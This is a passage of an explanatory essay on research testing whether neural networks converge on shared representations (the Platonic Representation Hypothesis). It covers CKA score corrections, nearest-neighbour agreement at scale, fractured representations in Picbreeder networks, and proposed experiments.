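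Li and colleagues also increased both kinds of overlap together by giving the two networks more shared categories, along with the images in those categories. For each experiment, they calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was 0.360 for data overlap alone, 0.566 for task overlap alone and 0.747 for both. They describe the combined effect as the strongest alignment, but these numbers measure how closely CKA followed overlap, not how high CKA was.

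Mutual information can be high whether CKA rises or falls. On CIFAR-100 test images, the fitted CKA fell from 0.76 to 0.65 as both kinds of overlap increased, and on another image set it barely changed. The task-only figure also comes from different images than the others. The experiments are good evidence that shared data and shared tasks can each make networks more alike, but they don't establish which matters more. Both networks in each pair had the same architecture, and none of the networks was close to the size of current commercial models.

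### Scores that grow with the network

Another objection is that larger models can look more alike without being more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. One is that a wide layer has many units, and with a limited number of stimuli some of them will correlate by chance. If two layers of d units contain only independent Gaussian noise, their linear CKA on n stimuli is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 stimuli, that is 0.5 for layers of 1,024 units and 0.8 for layers of 4,096. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller.

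Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer models offer 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and take the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. The corrected score is

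(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score s is below τ. If s is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, for instance, the corrected score is only 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and other measures of overall geometry showed similar drops. With mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They propose an "Aristotelian" refinement of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Calling it a refinement seems fair, because Huh and colleagues based their main claim on nearest neighbours and had found only a weak trend with CKA.

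The surviving agreement may be quite limited. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) joined all the items in each representation into a tree with the shortest possible links. About 88% of the links that image and language models shared were between nearest neighbours. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but the paper did not establish that they become more common as model size increases.

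### Neighbours among millions of pictures

An item's nearest neighbour depends heavily on which other items are in the set. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the test with far larger sets. In a larger set, the closest match may be a car in the same pose for an image network, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

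For one image network and one language model, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 image-text pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. Two models that both processed images, or both processed text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. When Koepke and colleagues instead made the number of neighbours 1% of the set, agreement between images and text stayed stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but not a single detailed representation, and they would expect overlapping internet data to produce those shared categories.

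Their evidence about detail is somewhat mixed. On ImageNet photographs with long captions, overall RSA between image and language models was only 51% to 58% of the level between image networks. Within individual categories, where one might expect the worst agreement, it was 77% to 85%. The sharp fall in shared neighbours is clearer evidence that the finest distinctions differ.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the original trend no longer held for recent language models, whose agreement with image networks had levelled off even as they improved at reasoning and general knowledge. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suggest that the captions were part of the reason. With detailed captions written by people, agreement again rose with scores on a test of general knowledge (r = 0.66), including after Gröger's correction. The trend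 remained when they shortened the captions to a tenth of their length, but it was weaker with noisy captions from Wikipedia. Agreement was not significantly related to mathematical ability.

Herbst and colleagues also found that, with good captions, separately trained image and language models scored above 0.3. This was higher than the score for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, but well below the score of about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. They used samples of 1,024 pairs, so their results restore the trend for broad similarities but don't resolve the objection about fine ones.

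All these scores describe where items lie in a representation, not how a model uses it. For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds the direction in a model's activations that most increases the chance of producing that word. These directions mostly matched between language and vision models after a rotation. Adding a rotated direction from a text-only model to part of an image's representation in a vision–language model changed which object that model reported there. This is stronger evidence than the scores provide that models share a usable structure, although the vision–language model had also learned from text.

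### The same picture from different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that better performance brings better representations. Their *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* is that ordinary training tends to split one regularity into several unconnected pieces (fracture) and to tie together things that should vary independently (entanglement).

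Kumar and colleagues draw their evidence from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each image. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same images, then changed individual weights in both kinds. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network for a skull smoothly opens the skull's mouth. Similar changes to the gradient-trained network tend to distort the picture incoherently, even though the two networks' pictures look the same before the weights are changed.

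*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives a simpler example with the function |x|. Unit r<sub>1</sub> equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and unit r<sub>2</sub> equals −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. One network could compute k(r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub>) and another ar<sub>1</sub> + br<sub>2</sub>, with k, a and b all equal to 1. The two networks have identical outputs and identical activations of r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>, so the CKA between those layers is 1. But doubling k makes both sides of the function steeper, while doubling a changes only one. A similarity score can therefore miss a difference in organisation that appears as soon as training continues.

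Lehman and Stanley tested this by repeatedly training networks to change one part of an image and then restore it. The Picbreeder networks preserved the rest of the image much better than the gradient-trained ones, provided the change suited their existing organisation. Training new networks to copy the Picbreeder representations also reduced the damage, which suggests that the representation itself was responsible for the advantage. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an extra loss term to encourage this kind of organisation during ordinary training.

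A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could reasonably reply that a network that draws a single skull has only one task, whereas Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that do many things well. The Picbreeder results don't show how large models are organised, but they do show that equal performance is not evidence of convergence. Networks trained by gradient descent might also converge on the same fractured organisation, and a high similarity score would not reveal that it was fractured.

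### Results that would separate the world from the data

If models converge because they share data, reducing the overlap should reduce their agreement, and making them more capable should not restore it. Li and colleagues trained networks on sets of images with none in common and still found a CKA of 0.45, but the images all came from one collection and covered the same categories. A stronger test would use sources that people had not selected in the same way, such as text from the web and video from cameras fixed to vehicles or animals. If agreement still rose with capability, including for fine distinctions in large samples, shared selection would be a poor explanation.

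Another test would be to edit the training text so that Lima appears mostly alongside Asian cities for one model and mostly alongside African cities for a second, while leaving both models enough correct distances to work out where Lima is. Models that rely on co-occurrence should place Lima on the wrong continent and disagree with each other. If more capable models trained on the same two texts both placed it in Peru, they would be converging on its real location despite the misleading co-occurrences.

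A less direct test is to examine the mistakes of existing models. Models that learned from the same sources should share those sources' errors, such as common misconceptions or towns that writers often confuse. If models are converging on an accurate representation of the world, these errors should disappear as the models improve. Some shared errors will have other causes, since an ambiguous photograph can mislead any network, so the most useful cases are independently measured facts that popular sources get wrong.
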